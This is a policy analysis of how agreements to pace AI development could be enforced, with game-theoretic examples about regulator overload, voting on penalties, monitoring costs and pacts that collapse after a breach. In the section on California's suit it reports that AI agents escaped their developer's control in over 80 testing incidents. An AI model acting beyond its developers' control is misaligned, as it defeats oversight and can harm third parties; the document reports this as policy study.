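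Courts became more severe after the London riots of August 2011, in which people committed more than 5,000 crimes in five days. *Does tougher sentencing deter crime?* (Jaitman and Machin, 2014) reports that courts were almost three times as likely to jail rioters immediately as they had been to jail similar offenders the year before. Rioters' sentences were also about two months longer than the usual 13 months. *Crime deterrence* (Bell, Jaitman and Machin, 2014) found that the kinds of crime rioters had committed fell significantly across London over the next six months, even in areas without riots.

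After courts gave rioters tougher sentences, other kinds of crime increased slightly, which suggests that some offenders switched to offences that courts were not punishing more heavily. The rioters had not expected the tougher sentences, so the sentences could not have deterred them. A similar delay in punishment would do more harm with AI. If several developers skipped a required wait and built much stronger models, harsh penalties a year later might deter the next breach, but the models would already exist.

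### When the rule-breakers have a vote

Enforcers sometimes give up even though they have enough staff and know who is responsible. In November 2003, the European Union's finance ministers declined to act on the European Commission's recommendations against France and Germany over their budget deficits. The European Central Bank warned that the decision carried "serious dangers" for the credibility of the EU's budget rules.

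The governments that had to enforce the rules were also bound by them. Italy's finance minister, quoted by RFE/RL, said France and Germany were among the countries that backed the decision. Only the Netherlands, Austria, Finland and Spain opposed it in the euro-area vote. Some of the other supporters may have expected to need the same leniency one day. An AI agreement that let its members vote on penalties would have this weakness too.

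In *Collective deterrence as a classification problem*, a majority rule usually gave a coalition of four states the best balance between a credible threat to an outsider and the risk of retaliating by mistake. The balance changes if the offender is a member. Suppose punishment needs three of four votes, each compliant member has an 80 per cent chance of voting for it, and members in breach always vote against. If one member is in breach, the other three must all agree, so the chance of punishment is 51 per cent. If two are in breach, only two members might vote for punishment, so neither offender can be punished.

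If two votes were enough, the chance of punishment would be 90 per cent with one member in breach and 64 per cent with two. But the chance of a wrongful punishment would rise from 0.4 to 5 per cent if nobody had breached and each of the four still had a 10 per cent chance of voting to punish. Stopping members in breach from voting would help, but only if the others could first agree on which members had breached.

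### One AI developer or several

No government has yet had to enforce a pacing rule against AI developers. The closest cases involve unsafe testing and the alleged copying of models.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face break-in, which he called "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). The state alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 (Xinhua, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*). The state is suing under California's laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances. It wants orders to change OpenAI's practices, any profits from the alleged violations, and $2,500 from each of two OpenAI entities for each violation of the unfair-practices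 law.

If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by both entities, the penalties would come to $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. A court could count violations differently, and the orders or the loss of profits could cost the company far more. L therefore depends on what the judge decides, and other developers cannot yet work out what a similar breach would cost them.

OpenAI's spokesperson said California's suit seemed to single out the company for a problem that every major AI lab had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). If courts or the public accept that argument, punishing any one developer looks less fair as more developers have the same problem, and d falls even for an enforcer with plenty of staff.

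Four days earlier, four nonprofits had sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX together, asking a judge to stop all five from developing or deploying new AI models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). The nonprofits open their complaint with the Hugging Face attack and several other incidents involving OpenAI's or Anthropic's models, but they seek an order against all five companies (Irreplaceable Education Fund, 2026, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*).

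One lawsuit against five companies can take up less of an enforcer's capacity than five separate ones. Halting all five would also remove the fear of falling behind, at least among them. But the prospect of such a halt gives each developer little reason to behave better than its rivals. California's suit gives each company a stronger reason to behave well, provided the state would also sue the others.

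The US government did much less about the three Chinese developers that Anthropic had accused of distillation. Just Security reported that, as of June 2026, companies that had copied models this way faced no meaningful legal or commercial consequences. Anthropic banned the accounts it found, but other accounts replaced them within hours.

The number of offenders does not seem to explain the lack of punishment. In January 2025, when DeepSeek was the only one under public suspicion, it had faced no such consequences either. The government also had legal tools available. That same month, it put another Chinese developer, Zhipu AI, on a trade blacklist for helping to modernise China's military.

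The consequences of punishing violators may explain more. The Just Security article recommends that the government blacklist all three companies and impose heavier sanctions if they continue, but acknowledges that China could retaliate by restricting exports of critical minerals. As part of a trade truce, the United States had also suspended a rule that extended blacklist restrictions to the subsidiaries of listed companies. A government with enough officials to punish three foreign companies may still be unwilling to risk a trade war over them.

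It is unclear how many AI cases any of these enforcers could handle at once. California went from a subpoena to a lawsuit in less than seven weeks, but filing a case takes much less work than winning one. Congress has not regulated AI development, according to Swenson, though the new Democratic majority may change this.

These cases are too few to show how AI enforcers respond to several offenders. California may have sued only OpenAI because it lacked the staff to sue others, because the Hugging Face attack was the worst incident, or because it plans to sue the others later. Suing other developers over less serious incidents would suggest that the state is becoming stricter, while ignoring equally serious ones would suggest that it is overloaded or reluctant to sue.

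### Agreements that end when somebody breaks them

An agreement between rival countries may have no regulator, so the only penalty for a breach is that the others stop complying too. The threat of a renewed race can deter the first breach. Once the race has resumed, more breaches bring no further penalty. Breaches are therefore complements, meaning that one increases the incentive to commit another, even if everyone knows who committed them.

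*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) models a pause in development between two countries, one of which is about six months ahead. Either can secretly resume. If the other finds out in time, it restarts too, and the two race. The table gives the value of each outcome to a country before it pays for monitoring.

| | Rival pauses | Rival advances |
|---|---|---|
| Country pauses | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| Country advances | 3.2 if the rival does not respond in time, 1.0 if it does | 1.0 |

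While the rival pauses, a secret advance is worth 3.2 if it goes undiscovered and 1.0 if it is discovered, compared with 2.5 for pausing. Advancing is therefore not worth the risk if the chance of discovery is at least 32 per cent. At 40 per cent, for example, advancing is worth 2.32, or 0.18 less than pausing. But if the rival is already racing, advancing is worth 0.4 more than pausing, so a race between the two is always an equilibrium, however good the monitoring is.

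A 32 per cent chance of discovery is enough to deter a country that weighs the odds in this way, but one that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three. The discovery also has to come before the cheating country catches up, which would take the country that is behind 12 months at the start of the pause. For a 32 per cent chance of discovering a breach in that time, inspectors would need to take no more than about 31 months on average to uncover one.

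That standard rises as the pause goes on. Both countries keep adding computing power for permitted uses, so a country that starts cheating later can catch up faster.

| Months into the pause | Months needed to catch up | Findings per month needed to deter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 |

Neither country would pay for more than 0.056 findings a month, because monitoring would then cost the country more than it gained from cooperating. The agreement therefore works only until month 18.9, even though neither side has broken it and the visible gap between them has not changed. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement would last until month 31.8. If monitoring cost twice as much, the agreement could not start. If the leading country needed two months to restart after a discovery, the agreement would last only until month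 10.9.

Countries can also make the agreement last longer by promising each other to do more safety research. In Gan's example, an agreement that requires the same amount of research from both countries lasts until month 25.5, because a safer pause is worth more to both. All these dates depend on values Gan chose for illustration, including how much each country cares about survival and control, so they are not predictions about a real treaty.

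An agreement between equally advanced countries is harder to keep. If overtaking the rival were enough to be decisive, no amount of monitoring could deter a secret advance, because a country that cheated would be ahead at once. If a decisive lead took 12 months of full-speed development, the agreement would last until month 12.4, but if it took only six, the agreement could not start. This would make a pact among leading AI companies harder to keep, because some of them are probably closer to one another than the two countries in Gan's main example.

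The threat to restart can also be too dangerous to carry out. Gan considers a scenario in which a race starting when the pause begins would have an 80 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe. The leading country would rather keep pausing than race, so its rival could cheat without fearing a response. After about six months of safety research, a race would be safe enough for the threat to become credible. The agreement would then work for only about four months, until month 10.4.

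Suppose ten developers make a similar pact, which ends as soon as anyone proves a breach. Each gains 1 by breaching and loses 3 if the pact ends, and each breach has a 60 per cent chance of discovery. A lone violator expects to lose 1.8 to gain 1, so no developer wants to breach first. If one developer is already secretly in breach, a second breach raises the chance that the pact ends from 60 to 84 per cent. This adds only 0.72 to the second violator's expected loss, so any developer that knew about the first breach would breach too. After the pact has ended, a developer loses nothing by breaching.

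False alarms make such a pact even more fragile. Gan assumes that inspectors never report a breach that did not happen. If there were a 1 per cent chance of a false report each month, and the parties always believed it, a three-year pause would have a 30 per cent chance of ending by mistake.

A milder response would leave the developers with something to lose. If one skipped a 60-day wait, for example, the pact could allow each of the others to skip one wait and then require everyone to comply again. The next breach would still put the rest of the agreement at risk. But the first violator would lose less, so the penalty would have to be more certain.

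### When overload and racing combine

Breaches can spread when an enforcer has limited capacity or when developers are racing each other, and they spread much sooner when both are true. In the earlier examples with ten developers, breaching became worthwhile once six rivals were in breach. In one example the regulator could pursue only two cases, and in the other the gain from breaching rose with each rival in breach. The table combines these conditions. The regulator can pursue two cases and always wins them, a punished developer loses 3, and the gain from breaching is 1 + 0.2k, where k is the number of rivals in breach.

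| Rivals in breach (k) | Gain from breaching | Chance of punishment | Expected loss | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 100% | 3.0 | −2.0 |
| 1 | 1.2 | 100% | 3.0 | −1.8 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 67% | 2.0 | −0.6 |
| 3 | 1.6 | 50% | 1.5 | +0.1 |
| 4 | 1.8 | 40% | 1.2 | +0.6 |
| 9 | 2.8 | 20% | 0.6 | +2.2 |

When the regulator is overloaded, breaching pays for a developer once three rivals do it. If the regulator could pursue all ten developers and won every case, racing alone would never make breaching pay, because the gain is at most 2.8 and the loss is 3. The earlier figure of six rivals for racing assumed a regulator that won only 70 per cent of its cases. If the overloaded regulator also won only 70 per cent, a developer would be indifferent between breaching and complying with just two rivals in breach.

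A smaller shock is therefore enough to make all ten developers break the rule. With overload alone, four developers that skipped the wait during a temporary shock complied again afterwards. Now each of the four gains by continuing to skip the wait, because three of its rivals are also skipping it, and the other six gain by joining them.

Universal compliance is still an equilibrium, but universal breach is much harder to rule out. The regulator must now be able to pursue ten cases instead of four, or to impose a loss above 14 instead of 5.

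Announcing the order of punishment still works, but only by a small margin, because the first developer on the list is certain to lose 3 if it breaches and can gain at most 2.8. If the regulator wins only 70 per cent of its cases, that developer's expected loss falls to 2.1. It would then breach if it expected at least six of the others to do so, and it would again be an equilibrium for every developer to breach.
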